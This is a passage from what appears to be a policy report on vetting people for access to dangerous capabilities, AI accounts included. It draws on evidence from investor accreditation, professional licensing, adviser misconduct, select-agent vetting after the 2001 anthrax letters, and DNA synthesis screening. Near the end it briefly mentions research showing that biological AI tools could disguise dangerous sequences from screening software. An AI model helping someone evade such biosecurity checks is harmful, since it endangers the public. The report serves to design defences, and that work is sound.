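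If accredited and non-accredited investors were equally likely to give in to each pitch, accredited investors would need to hear about 1.7 times as many to produce the SEC survey's rates of 16.6% and 10.1%. Kieffer and Mottola found that people received 22% more kinds of suspect offer for every ten years of age, 33% more if they had a college degree and 26% more if their household income was at least $50,000. Applying those figures to the ages, degrees and incomes in the SEC survey gives a rough estimate that accredited investors receive only about 1.3 times as many offers. The real ratio is probably higher, because a $50,000 threshold doesn't capture any extra offers that the very rich attract. Greater exposure to pitches could therefore explain much or perhaps all of the gap, but the existing data aren't enough to confirm that.

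Another way to deal with exposure is to study only people who have encountered a scam. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) asked what separates those who lose money from those who don't. The Better Business Bureau, which collects consumers' reports of scams, summarised the results in a brief (BBB 2019). Of the 1,408 people surveyed, 23% had lost money, 30% had engaged with the scammer without losing any and 47% had not engaged. The brief lists a household income of $50,000 or less and low financial literacy as risk factors.

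That is the opposite of the pattern in investment fraud, and it is consistent with richer people encountering more investment scams without being worse at resisting them. But the study covered scams of every kind, so it doesn't show how a millionaire would respond to a private fund, even if a low income makes someone more vulnerable to a fake job offer.

Admission can increase a person's exposure to fraud, so someone designing a gate can't treat exposure only as a nuisance to adjust for. Sellers of private offerings have good reason to look for people who qualify, and the restriction may also help them sell. Kieffer and Mottola describe fraudsters making an investment seem more valuable by claiming that only a limited number of people can have it. A seller whose offering is open only to accredited investors can truthfully make a version of that claim. Similarly, criminals may try to trick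 approved users of AI accounts with loosened safeguards more often than ordinary customers, because approved users have access that attackers want.

### When a loss means the test has failed

A rule that admits people because they can afford to lose money fails only when someone loses more than they can bear. By that standard, the averages in the GPB case look less damning than the headlines. The 17,000 investors put in about $1.8 billion, or roughly $106,000 each. In South Carolina, more than 320 people invested over $28 million, an average of about $88,000.

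GPB estimated in June 2019 that its funds' assets were worth over 40% less than investors had put in, according to the New Jersey complaint. The average investor would have lost at least $42,000, before subtracting the monthly payments they had already received. For someone who only just passed the net-worth test, that would be about 4% of their wealth, a loss many such people could absorb.

Some people invested far more than they could spare, which an average does not show. Kelly (2026), in *GPB, the priest and a get out of jail card*, quotes a New York Times report that the victims were mostly "mom and pop investors" and that some lost their retirement savings. Those people had passed a wealth test that is supposed to rule out such losses. No public breakdown shows how many there were.

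GPB stopped making steady payments in 2018, and a court did not approve a plan to return money to investors until April 2025 (SEC, *Court Grants Receiver's Distribution Request to Return Funds to GPB Capital Investors*, 2025). A retiree who had counted on the monthly income would have needed other money for those seven years. Net worth alone does not show whether an investor could wait that long.

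The wealth test looks worse if its purpose is to admit people who can judge an offer for themselves. An investor who can afford to lose money on a failed car dealership may still be unable to tell that its owner has invented the profits. Anti-fraud law covers private offerings as well as public ones, so regulators can punish the seller afterwards, but the buyer has to spot the lie before paying. The GPB case does not settle the question, because false audited accounts can mislead skilled investors too. A fairer assessment of investors' judgement would count the people who turned GPB down and compare their wealth with that of the buyers, but court records leave out those who declined.

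The studies give no good reason to think that wealthy people are better at resisting a persuasive seller. In the SEC survey and the investment-fraud studies, better-off people report more trouble. The difference falls to about zero after adjusting for the offers they receive, though this estimate is very uncertain. An AI developer that gave a wealthy customer access to a dangerous capability would have little assurance that the customer would see through a criminal posing as a colleague or supplier.

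Better evidence would separate the effect of access from the effect of judgement. To measure the effect of access, researchers could compare people just above the $1 million threshold with people just below it, who should be alike in most other ways. They would need to know how much each person invested and what share of their savings they lost. A higher rate of serious losses just above the threshold would suggest that admission itself caused harm.

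Measuring people's judgement would require giving them all the same sales pitch. Kieffer and Mottola describe a field test that came close. A telemarketer with experience of high-pressure selling phoned people about an oil-and-gas investment. Some had attended a 90-minute anti-fraud workshop three days earlier, while others had signed up for one the following week. Of those still waiting for the workshop, 36% agreed to give their contact details, compared with 18% of those who had attended. Giving contact details is a much smaller step than investing savings, and the test was too short to show whether the effect wore off. But repeating it with a record of each person's wealth could show whether richer people are better at refusing.

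## Professional licences and exams as a test of competence and honesty

The 90-minute workshop in that field test halved the share of people who gave a telemarketer their contact details, so brief teaching can change people's behaviour for at least three days. A professional licence usually demands much more. It can require years of training, an exam and a background check, and holders who misbehave may lose it. Unlike wealth, it can't be inherited. But each part of a licence measures something different, so anyone who accepts one as evidence needs to know which part they are relying on.

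### The parts of a licence

| Part | Trait it could indicate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Competence, and custody if the course covers safekeeping | People can attend without learning |
| Exam | Competence in the subjects tested | Knowledge fades after the exam |
| Background check | Good intent, judged by past conduct | First-time offenders have clean records |
| Fee | Ability to bear a loss, but barely | Most fees are small, and an employer may pay |
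| Continuing duties, such as inspections and refresher courses | Competence and custody | They mean little if nobody checks |
| Threat of losing the licence | Good intent, or at least restraint | It requires detection and a career worth keeping |

An exam can show that candidates know the rules, but not that they will follow them, because a dishonest candidate can work out which answer the examiner wants. A background check is better evidence of intent, though it finds only people who have already been caught. Duties that continue after licensing can show how a person works now. In the early twentieth century, for example, New York City's midwives had to keep their homes and equipment open to inspection at all times.

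Many licences lack some of these parts. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how much the requirements for a state licence vary. Painting contractors in Massachusetts only have to pay $250. Plumbers in Rhode Island have to be at least 22, have five years' experience, attend a short class, pass two exams and pay $737.

### Letting licence holders past the wealth test

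Since 2020 the SEC has counted anyone with a Series 7, 65 or 82 licence in good standing as an accredited investor, regardless of wealth. Series 7 is for people who sell most kinds of securities, Series 65 for investment advisers and Series 82 for people who sell private offerings. The SEC's reason, quoted in Orcutt's *Amending Regulation D's Accredited-Investor Definition to Allow Natural Persons to Opt Out*, was that such investors "have demonstrated the requisite ability to assess an investment opportunity". The 2020 amendments also let knowledgeable employees of a private fund invest in that fund.

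In the SEC economists' survey, 1.7% of people said they held one of the three licences. Carman and colleagues found that 61% of this group, or about 1% of all adults, qualified as accredited investors only through their licence. Only 28% of the group also passed the net-worth test. The licence route therefore seems to admit mostly people who would fail the wealth test.

The licence route probably adds far fewer people than the survey implies, because about four times as many people claimed a licence as the industry counts. If one million people hold one, and 61% of them qualify in no other way, the route adds about 610,000 people. Carman and colleagues suggest that some respondents didn't know what the licences were, or had held one only in the past. These people had little reason to lie to a survey, so a gatekeeper should check a claimed licence against the regulator's register even when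 the applicant seems honest.

In September 2026, the SEC asked for comments on an investor exam that would open private offerings to people who know about finance but don't work in it. Nobody can take the exam yet, because the SEC has not adopted it and the INVEST Act was still pending in the Senate at last report.

Unlike people who hold a full licence, people who passed such an exam would have no professional duties and no career to lose. That matters less for private offerings, where investors mainly risk their own money, than it would for a tool that can hurt other people.

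Retakes could also make the exam easier to pass by luck. If an unprepared person had a 20% chance of passing at each sitting, 67% of unprepared people would pass within five sittings. Sellers would have a reason to coach these candidates, since each pass would create another possible customer.

Orcutt, a law professor, would go further and let people who don't meet the definition give up its protection and invest anyway. Under this proposal, the SEC would first try the opt-out with offerings that sellers can't advertise. An opt-out would make no sense for an AI system that can break into networks, because its user can't accept the risk on behalf of a hospital whose network might be attacked.

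### Stricter licences for home repairs

Farronato and colleagues tested whether customers value licences and whether stricter rules lead to better work. They used data on more than a million requests from a large US website where professionals send customers quotes for services such as plumbing and painting.

Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the website typically verified it and displayed a badge about six days later. This delay let the researchers compare how often customers hired a professional just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change, but a professional's first customer review produced a clear jump in hiring.

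The researchers also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements. Fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person. Customers may trust the law to keep unqualified people out, since 53% supported licensing rules and only 16% opposed them. The published version (Farronato and colleagues, 2024) adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

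The researchers measured how strict the rules were by combining each state's fees, exams and requirements for age, education and experience into one score, for 18 occupations across 44 states. Where the score was one standard deviation higher, customers received 2.2% fewer quotes and paid 3.2% more. They were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the website again. About 48% of hires led to a five-star review, and the margin of error rules out an increase in that share of much more than one percentage point.

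Customers can see that a tap has stopped dripping, but not that the wiring behind a wall could start a fire in ten years. Farronato and colleagues warn that their measures could miss hidden dangers, harm to other people and rare but serious mistakes. A gate on a dangerous capability is meant to prevent those harms. The study is therefore good evidence that strict licences raise prices, but weak evidence about whether they improve safety.

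### Midwife licences and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from early twentieth-century America. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require licences for midwives. At the start of this period, most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so it is easier to connect a licence to an outcome than in a modern hospital.

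The researchers compared changes in maternal deaths between states that adopted licensing for midwives and states that had not. Licensing reduced the death rate by 7–8%, a large gain given that the average over the whole period was 648 deaths per 100,000 live births. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same, a 7% fall in all maternal deaths means about 18% fewer deaths among women attended by midwives.

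General improvements in hygiene could have produced the same pattern, so Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths that midwives could not have affected. Licensing made no significant difference to deaths from tetanus or from bacterial infection outside childbirth. Before the laws took effect, maternal deaths had not begun to fall faster in the licensing states. These checks make it more likely that the licences were responsible.

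The least demanding licences also reduced deaths. Mississippi judged applicants, without an exam, on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. In states where a midwife could qualify through basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, deaths fell by about 5%. States that required an exam instead saw no greater benefit. States that required graduation from a midwifery school seemed to do better, but the researchers could not rule out that all three kinds of licence worked equally well.

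### Why the results differ between trades

Anderson and colleagues measured what happened when states first began to license midwives, who had been unregulated. Farronato and colleagues left out occupations and states without state licensing rules, so they compared strict rules with milder ones. The first few requirements may remove the worst practitioners and teach the most important habits, while later ones mainly add cost.

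The midwives' most dangerous mistakes also had simple remedies, whereas good interior design is harder to reduce to a short list of rules. A common cause of death was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could spread with unwashed hands. Training stressed cleanliness, leaving the birth alone where possible and calling a doctor when something went wrong. Licensing reduced deaths from the fever by about 8%.

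Enforcement probably mattered too. Officials enforced the midwife laws more strictly in cities, and deaths fell by about 9% in towns and cities of more than 10,000 people. The estimated fall in rural areas was about 4%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The effect of a midwifery licence depends on what it replaces. In a working paper, Kiser used US birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began licensing midwives who are not nurses. These licences gave mothers more choice, and home births rose by 20–30%. Kiser found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies. The change mattered most to low-risk mothers, for whom any effect on safety would be harder to detect.

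Gains like those from the early midwife laws are unusual. Farronato and colleagues list earlier studies that found no benefit or a negative effect from stricter licensing of electricians, dentists, accountants and several other occupations. Stricter licensing of teachers did bring some improvement, mainly in high-income areas.

### Licences that protect the people who hold them

Critics of licensing argue that it protects established practitioners from competition. The higher prices for home repairs support this argument, and so does a study of dentists that Anderson and colleagues describe. The study found that Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the strictest dental licensing had no healthier teeth than other recruits, but it also found evidence that licensing made basic dental care more expensive.

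The midwife laws also had self-interested supporters. Doctors competed with midwives for patients and blamed them for puerperal fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers died at higher rates under doctors' care than under the care of trained midwives. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had too little political influence to resist the campaign.

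Midwife licensing laws still saved lives, so the motives of a licence's supporters are a poor guide to its effects. The benefit was concentrated in states with relatively large black populations, where more women relied on midwives. A better way to answer critics of licensing is to ask what each requirement adds. Basic instruction made childbirth safer, but there is only weak evidence that adding an exam helped further. Someone designing a gate for dangerous AI capabilities could ask the same question about an expensive certificate that large firms can easily afford for their staff but independent researchers cannot.

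### Misconduct among licensed advisers

People expect a licence to show honesty as well as competence. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) tested for honesty in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, using the records of about 1.2 million US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. All had registered with FINRA, and most had to pass at least one exam to work.

The researchers counted only the more serious entries on an adviser's record, such as criminal and regulatory offences, dismissals after allegations, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award. Of all advisers, 7.28% had at least one such entry, and 0.60% received a new one in any given year. The median payment to customers was $40,000, so most cases were more than clerical errors. Some settlements may not reflect real wrongdoing, but the records also omit misconduct that nobody noticed or reported.

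Misconduct was concentrated in a small group. Of the advisers with a misconduct record, 27% had more than one entry, compared with about 2% if misconduct were random. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to receive a new entry in a given year. Nine years after an offence, their risk was still more than double the average.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a gate that admits only licensed advisers with clean records. Of 100,000 advisers, 7,280 already have a misconduct entry, and about 600 will receive a new one in the next year. If advisers with a record have five times the average risk, they account for about 218 of the 600. The gate would admit the other 382 future offenders (64%) and 92,338 of the 99,400 other advisers (93%). The likelihood ratio is 0.64 / 0.93, or about 0.7. Checking the record adds useful information to the licence,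 but nearly two-thirds of the next year's offenders would still pass.

The study includes no unlicensed advisers, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio for the licence itself. Licensing may keep out many people who would behave worse, but it clearly doesn't keep out everyone who will cheat a customer.

A clean record may also mean less in other professions. Egan and colleagues note that doctors face malpractice claims at an annual rate of about 1%, close to the advisers' misconduct rate, but the claims are spread so widely that more than half of US doctors have faced one. A past claim is therefore weaker evidence that a particular doctor is unusually risky, and refusing every doctor with one would exclude most of the profession.

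### What an ethics exam changes

An exam could improve honesty by failing dishonest candidates or by making candidates more honest as they study. A change to the Series 66, an exam for investment advisers, helps distinguish between these explanations. In 2010, the share of questions on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, and technical questions replaced them.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter's *Can ethics be taught?* (2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year, but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. If 6 in every 1,000 advisers who took the newer version offended each year, about 4.5 in every 1,000 who took the older one would. MIT Sloan's 2019 summary of the research, also titled *Can ethics be taught?*, reports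 a similar difference for fraud, theft and deception.

People who took the older exam qualified earlier, so the comparison could partly reflect other differences between generations of advisers. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing people with similar experience and qualifications. They concluded that the exam had changed what advisers considered acceptable conduct, and that neither knowledge of particular rules nor a change in who qualified could explain the whole result.

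The differences among advisers fit that conclusion. The ethics questions made the most difference to the least experienced people and little or none to those who had already committed misconduct. If the questions had worked mainly by screening out dishonest candidates, the older exam should have made a difference in that group too. The effect was also weaker at firms where misconduct was common.

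A course on safe use could reduce carelessness and temptation among ordinary users by preparing new users before they develop bad habits. It is little help against someone who applies in order to attack a hospital, because that person has already decided what to do and can memorise the answers.

Ethics training also affected where people chose to work. After Wells Fargo admitted in 2016 to opening millions of fake accounts, the advisers most likely to leave were those who had passed the older exam, which had more ethics questions (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*). Across the industry, departures by such advisers in one year predicted a greater chance of scandal at the firm in the next. A gatekeeper who trusts applicants because of their employer could treat a similar wave of departures as a reason to reassess that trust. The study did not assess whether the additional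 ethics questions left advisers less able to give good financial advice.

### What the risk of losing a career deters

The threat of losing a licence can restrain people whom an exam would not change. How well it does so depends on how likely they are to be caught and how much they would then lose. Egan and colleagues measured part of that loss by following advisers for a year after new misconduct appeared on their records.

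| What happened in the following year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Found another job in the industry, among those who left their firm | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms fairly often dismiss advisers for misconduct, but other firms undo much of this punishment by hiring them. An adviser with new misconduct is only 18 percentage points more likely than a colleague to be out of the industry a year later. Those who find new jobs still tend to move to less desirable firms that pay less. These firms also employ more people with misconduct records and are less likely to dismiss them for a new offence.

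Regulators themselves remove few advisers. FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 in 2015. If 0.60% of the 644,000 registered advisers receive a new misconduct entry each year, that is about 3,900 people. Even if everyone suspended or barred was in that group, more than four in five of the group would have kept their registration.

There is some evidence that advisers behave better when they have more to lose. Egan and colleagues found that each additional qualification was associated with a roughly 5% lower chance of misconduct. They suggest this may be because more qualified advisers have more to lose, but it could also be that careful people collect more qualifications. The pattern doesn't hold for every exam. Advisers who had passed the Series 65 or 66 were about 50% more likely than average to engage in new misconduct, perhaps because giving investment advice creates more opportunities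 for it.

A study that varied the penalty while leaving the exam unchanged would measure deterrence better. Researchers could compare similar advisers before and after a regulator began banning people for a first serious offence. If misconduct fell among people who had already qualified, the exam could not be the reason. Without such a study, the evidence that ethics teaching changes behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the threat of losing a licence does.

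### When a licence is informative

Suppose two people with the same type of licence apply for access. One has practised for 12 years, has a clean public record and would lose a good income if the regulator withdrew the licence. The other passed the exam last year, has never practised and doesn't plan to. The second applicant's licence shows little more than that they passed the exam.

A gatekeeper can tell these applicants apart by checking the regulator's register and disciplinary records, and by asking what work they do now. The licence also has to be relevant to the access the applicant wants. A Series 7 licence is reasonable evidence that someone understands securities, but no evidence that they can safely test a company's network. The security certifications that AI developers accept are more relevant to that task, but they too may only show what someone knew on the day of the exam.

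An experienced professional has a career to lose, but that deters misuse only if the regulator would hear about the misuse and could act on it. A securities regulator may never learn that an adviser misused an AI account, and may have no power to punish misuse unrelated to finance. A developer that wants to rely on a licence as a deterrent would need an agreement to report misuse to the licensing body, and that body would need rules that let it suspend the holder. Otherwise the applicant risks only the AI account, which someone planning an attack expects to lose anyway.

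## Vetting people who handle pathogens, controlled drugs and synthetic DNA

The rules on who may handle dangerous materials mainly protect third parties, so they are closer precedents for AI than the rules on who may invest. They also rely less on any single test. Some checks apply to a person, some to an institution and some to a transaction, such as a shipment or prescription.

| Material | Who does the checking | Checks on people and institutions | Checks on transactions |
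|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens and toxins (US) | Federal agencies, including the FBI | Inspection of the laboratory and a records check on each person | Approval of each transfer and of some experiments |
| Controlled drugs (US) | State boards, the federal drug agency and pharmacists | Professional licence and federal registration | Databases of earlier prescriptions |
| Synthetic DNA | Mostly the companies that make it | Customer's identity and affiliation | Comparison of the order with the DNA of dangerous organisms |
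| Explosive precursors (EU) | Mostly sellers | Evidence that the buyer is a professional user | Reports of suspicious purchases |

Explosive precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives.

### Who could work with anthrax in 2001

A 1996 US law created a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm, but it regulated their transfer more than their possession. At the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks, the federal government had no systematic record of which laboratories held anthrax, according to the National Academies.

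KPBS's *Anthrax Case Raises Concerns About Lab Security* (2008) describes how this worked at Fort Detrick in Maryland, home of the Army's infectious-disease laboratory. A laboratory that kept its anthrax in one place did not have to register. Some scientists had security clearances, but only to read classified documents, and Dave Franz, a former commander of the laboratory, said they did not need one to work with the pathogens. David Danley, who worked there, remembered having no locks on the doors.

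In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that 22 people fell ill and five of them died. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics because they might have been exposed, and a postal centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. One of the dead was a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who probably caught the disease from mail contaminated by the letters.

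### The case against Bruce Ivins

Investigators looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. Steven Hatfill became widely known as one of them in August 2002. He had worked at Fort Detrick until 1999 and had almost unrestricted access there to the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters. Investigators later ruled him out because genetic tests had led them to a particular flask of spores, and he had never had access to the rooms where the laboratory kept it.

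Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, created and looked after the spores in that flask. The Department of Justice also pointed to the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory just before each mailing, and said it had ruled out everyone else with access to the flask. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008. The department concluded that Ivins had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

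No court tested that conclusion, and the scientific evidence for it is weaker than the department stated. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, concludes that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch. If the spores did come from the flask, someone had grown them again before mailing them.

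The committee could not say what skills the attacker needed, and it estimated the preparation time at anywhere from two or three days to several months. It did not review the rest of the criminal investigation and took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

Much of the case is useful to someone designing a gate, whoever posted the letters, because the Army gave a scientist access to anthrax without finding out things it would have wanted to know.

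### What the background checks missed

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists to study Ivins's medical records. *Panel*, a 2011 Associated Press story published by CBS News, reports that Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980. He left this history off the annual medical forms, but named a psychiatrist on other disclosure forms and signed several waivers of medical privacy. Although the waivers gave them permission, the background investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read the records.

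The panel argued that Ivins's history would have disqualified him from a secret clearance, and so from access to anthrax. This is hard to reconcile with Franz's account that scientists could handle the pathogens without a secret clearance. A more thorough investigation would have kept Ivins away from anthrax only if his access had depended on the result.

After the attacks, everyone at the laboratory had to go through screening, and Franz told WUWF (2008) that nobody was exempt because of long service. Ivins passed the screening. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

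The FBI had also begun its own checks on people with access to select agents. According to 6abc, Ivins would have had to state on a form whether a court had ever found him mentally unfit or an institution had ever committed him. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that voluntary treatment does not count, even in hospital. There are good reasons for that rule, since most people who see a psychiatrist are no danger to anyone and a harsher rule would discourage them from getting help. But it also means someone could have told a therapist about violent plans and still passed.

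Ivins's colleagues knew things that no form covered. The panel found that many of them saw signs of his deterioration in the final months, including a black eye from a drunken fall, and did not report them. The Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house, but allowed him into other laboratories until March 2008. According to a Washington Post report cited in FAS's *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008), he did not lose all laboratory access until July.

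Michael Woods, a former head of national security law at the FBI, told KPBS that any system will miss someone. He said investigators find only what they look for, and that reading everyone's medical records would slow a process that could already take 18 months.

### How the pathogen gate works now

The US government now regulates the possession of dangerous pathogens as well as their transfer. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, vets the institution first. A laboratory that wants to work with Ebola virus, for example, must describe its building and the planned work, and name everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must usually renew at least every three years. The program had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024. Inspectors, who can arrive unannounced, made 196 visits that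 year.

Each person then needs a security risk assessment from the FBI, which set up a unit for this work in April 2003, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*. The assessment is a search of electronic records for specific facts that legally disqualify a person, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or suspected involvement in terrorism. Approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people had current approval at the end of 2024.

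The programme also controls what approved people do. It has to authorise every transfer in advance, and it approved 231 in 2024. Some experiments need separate permission, including those that would make a pathogen resistant to a drug doctors rely on. A registered laboratory that wants to take on a new line of work has to amend its registration, and laboratories did this 126 times in 2024. Approval therefore covers a particular person doing particular work in a particular place. An AI developer could copy this by approving each account only for a described project.

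Laboratories must also keep inventories and report anything missing. In 2024 they reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping problems.

However, an inventory is a weak safeguard against the theft of pathogens. PBS reports that examiners who studied security at Fort Detrick saw little chance of detecting a theft from a flask, because a malicious worker could hide the loss or grow more of the pathogen. A year with no reported thefts could therefore include an undetected one. Similarly, an approved AI user can copy a working attack program out of a conversation and pass it on, and nothing will be missing from the developer's systems.

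### Watching people after they pass

The rules became stricter again for the most dangerous agents. The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) called for security that matches the risk of each agent. The resulting rule, in the Federal Register (2012), created a top category called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to monitor everyone who has it. By the end of 2024, these requirements applied to 119 of the 230 institutions.

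The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives three examples of the insiders these assessments are meant to identify: an impostor who joins a laboratory to steal from it, an honest worker whom someone else coerces or manipulates, and a legitimate worker who misuses an agent after a major life change. A records check at hiring has some chance of catching the impostor but almost none of catching a worker whose circumstances change years later.

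Monitoring depends on people noticing changes and reporting them, so laboratories need ways for staff to report concerns about themselves or a colleague. The guidance also recommends letting people opt out of Tier 1 work, protecting people who report concerns, and planning for false reports.

These measures address what went wrong among Ivins's colleagues, but it isn't clear how well they work. People are reluctant to report someone they have worked beside for 20 years, especially if the report could end their colleague's career. The option to step back voluntarily may help, because it gives a struggling scientist and a worried colleague an alternative to an accusation.

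AI developers would find this part of the system hard to copy because, even if they see everything an approved user types, they don't see the user come to work with a black eye. Only an employer could notice that, which is a reason to approve people through organisations that supervise them.

### Few refusals, and two ways to read them

Very few people fail the FBI's records check. In 2024 the check identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, while the programme granted 4,210 approvals, a refusal rate of about 0.4%.

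| Reason for refusal in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime with a possible sentence of more than a year | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Court finding of mental unfitness | 1 |
| Under indictment for a crime with a possible sentence of more than a year | 1 |

Nobody was on the list for suspected terrorism. The reasons people were listed are proxies, and some have little to do with whether a person would start an epidemic. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

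Earlier applicants did better on appeal. The National Research Council reported in 2009 that the programme had refused 192 of 31,349 applications (0.6%). Of the refused applicants, 58 appealed and 22 won. At least 11% of the refusals were therefore mistakes by the programme's own standards, and the true share may be higher because most refused applicants didn't appeal.

In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, took the low refusal rate as a sign that institutions were already screening people effectively before sending names to the FBI. The National Research Council pointed out that an overly lax check would produce the same low rate. Without knowing how many dangerous people apply, nobody can tell which explanation is right. An AI developer that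 published only the percentage of applicants it turned away would leave outsiders with the same problem.

Refusal counts also leave out people who never apply. NSABB worried that heavy vetting would push talented young researchers into other fields and send some of the research abroad. The number of registered institutions has generally fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The burden of the rules may have contributed, but the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Approval can take years. One of the seven institutions that the programme approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

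### Why a stricter personality test would struggle

After the FBI named Ivins, many proposals aimed to find dangerous people before they act, for example with psychological tests or lie detectors. This is difficult because very few applicants are dangerous. The National Research Council illustrates the problem with a hypothetical lie-detector test of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The examiners can make the test strict or lenient.

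| Setting | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.24 |
| Lenient | 8 of 10 | About 40 of 9,990 | 0.80 |

The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses most of the spies. The strict test catches 8 spies but flags 1,606 people, so someone has to investigate about 200 employees for each spy caught. That might be worthwhile if the follow-up is quick and fair. Refusing everyone who is flagged would be ruinous for a specialised laboratory, because only a handful of people in the country may be able to do the job.

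Real tests may be worse than this one. NSABB reviewed the methods that nuclear and chemical weapons programmes use, which can include psychological evaluations, lie detectors and credit checks. It found very little evidence that many of these assessments could identify an insider who would misuse pathogens, and advised against a national programme based on them. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the psychiatric panel on the Ivins case believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

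The Army's July 2008 regulations reasonably barred people who behaved aggressively or threateningly from working with lethal agents. But FAS noted that the potentially disqualifying traits also included "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness". Supervisors who applied those criteria strictly could exclude some very good scientists.

Extra screening can also make an institution careless about other safeguards. The National Research Council cites a warning from organisational psychologists that theft could rise if employers introduce an honesty test for new staff and then stop using cameras, even if the test works a little. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it vetted users carefully and then stopped monitoring what they did.

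NSABB preferred to rely on engaged managers and a culture in which people feel responsible for security. Many of the experts it consulted called this the best defence against insiders. Their view is an opinion rather than a measured result, and Fort Detrick also had experienced managers.

### Genuine licences and pill mills

A US doctor who wants to prescribe opioids needs a state licence and a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal drug agency. These requirements didn't prevent pill mills, which were clinics whose doctors prescribed large quantities of opioids with little or no medical reason. The doctors didn't need to forge anything, because their credentials already allowed them to prescribe opioids.

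A pill mill is hard to detect from its doctor's credentials or from a single prescription, which may look just like one for a broken hip. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many prescriptions, which prescription monitoring programmes make possible. Pharmacies record the controlled drugs they supply in these state databases, so a doctor can see whether a patient has already collected the same pills through other clinics. Some states let doctors decide when to check the database, and others require them to check it before prescribing.

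Requiring doctors to check a patient's prescription record mostly helps honest doctors catch dishonest patients. It does little to stop a corrupt doctor, who can see that the patient has been to four other clinics and write the prescription anyway. To catch that doctor, a regulator has to sort the same records by prescriber. If a small number of doctors account for a large share of the pills, the regulator can start with them. But high volume is only another proxy for misconduct, because cancer specialists and hospice doctors may also prescribe far more opioids than a typical family doctor.

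Checking the person therefore catches different problems from checking the transaction. The licence keeps out people with no medical training, and the database can reveal what trained people do with their access. Someone who does not profit from the findings must review the database.

### DNA by post

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories. To keep dangerous sequences from the wrong people, a company can check who the customer is and compare the order with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins. It needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming from a stranger.

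In a 2024 test, most of the synthetic DNA providers shipped fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The reconstructed virus is on the Federal Select Agent Program's list, so a US laboratory that wants to keep it must register and pass an inspection, and everyone with access needs an FBI check. Turning the fragments into a working virus would take considerable skill, but strict controls on the finished material lose much of their value if controls on the parts are weaker.

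The test is unusually informative because it measured false admissions directly, without waiting for an attack. It provides only one of the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio, since it did not measure how many legitimate orders the companies delayed or refused. It also did not measure how often real attackers place such orders. Still, a high pass rate among test orders is strong evidence that the screening was weak.

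Screening may also become harder as biological AI tools improve. Carter and Butchello describe a study of whether such tools could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. The researchers decided that some of their data and tools could help people evade the checks, so these are now available only through tiered access.

People can also avoid vetting by collecting pathogens from nature. NSABB noted that most select agents occur naturally in places such as soil or infected animals, so even perfect laboratory security would remove only part of the risk. Similarly, restricting an AI model removes only part of the risk if a freely available model can do much of the same.

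### A farm as a front

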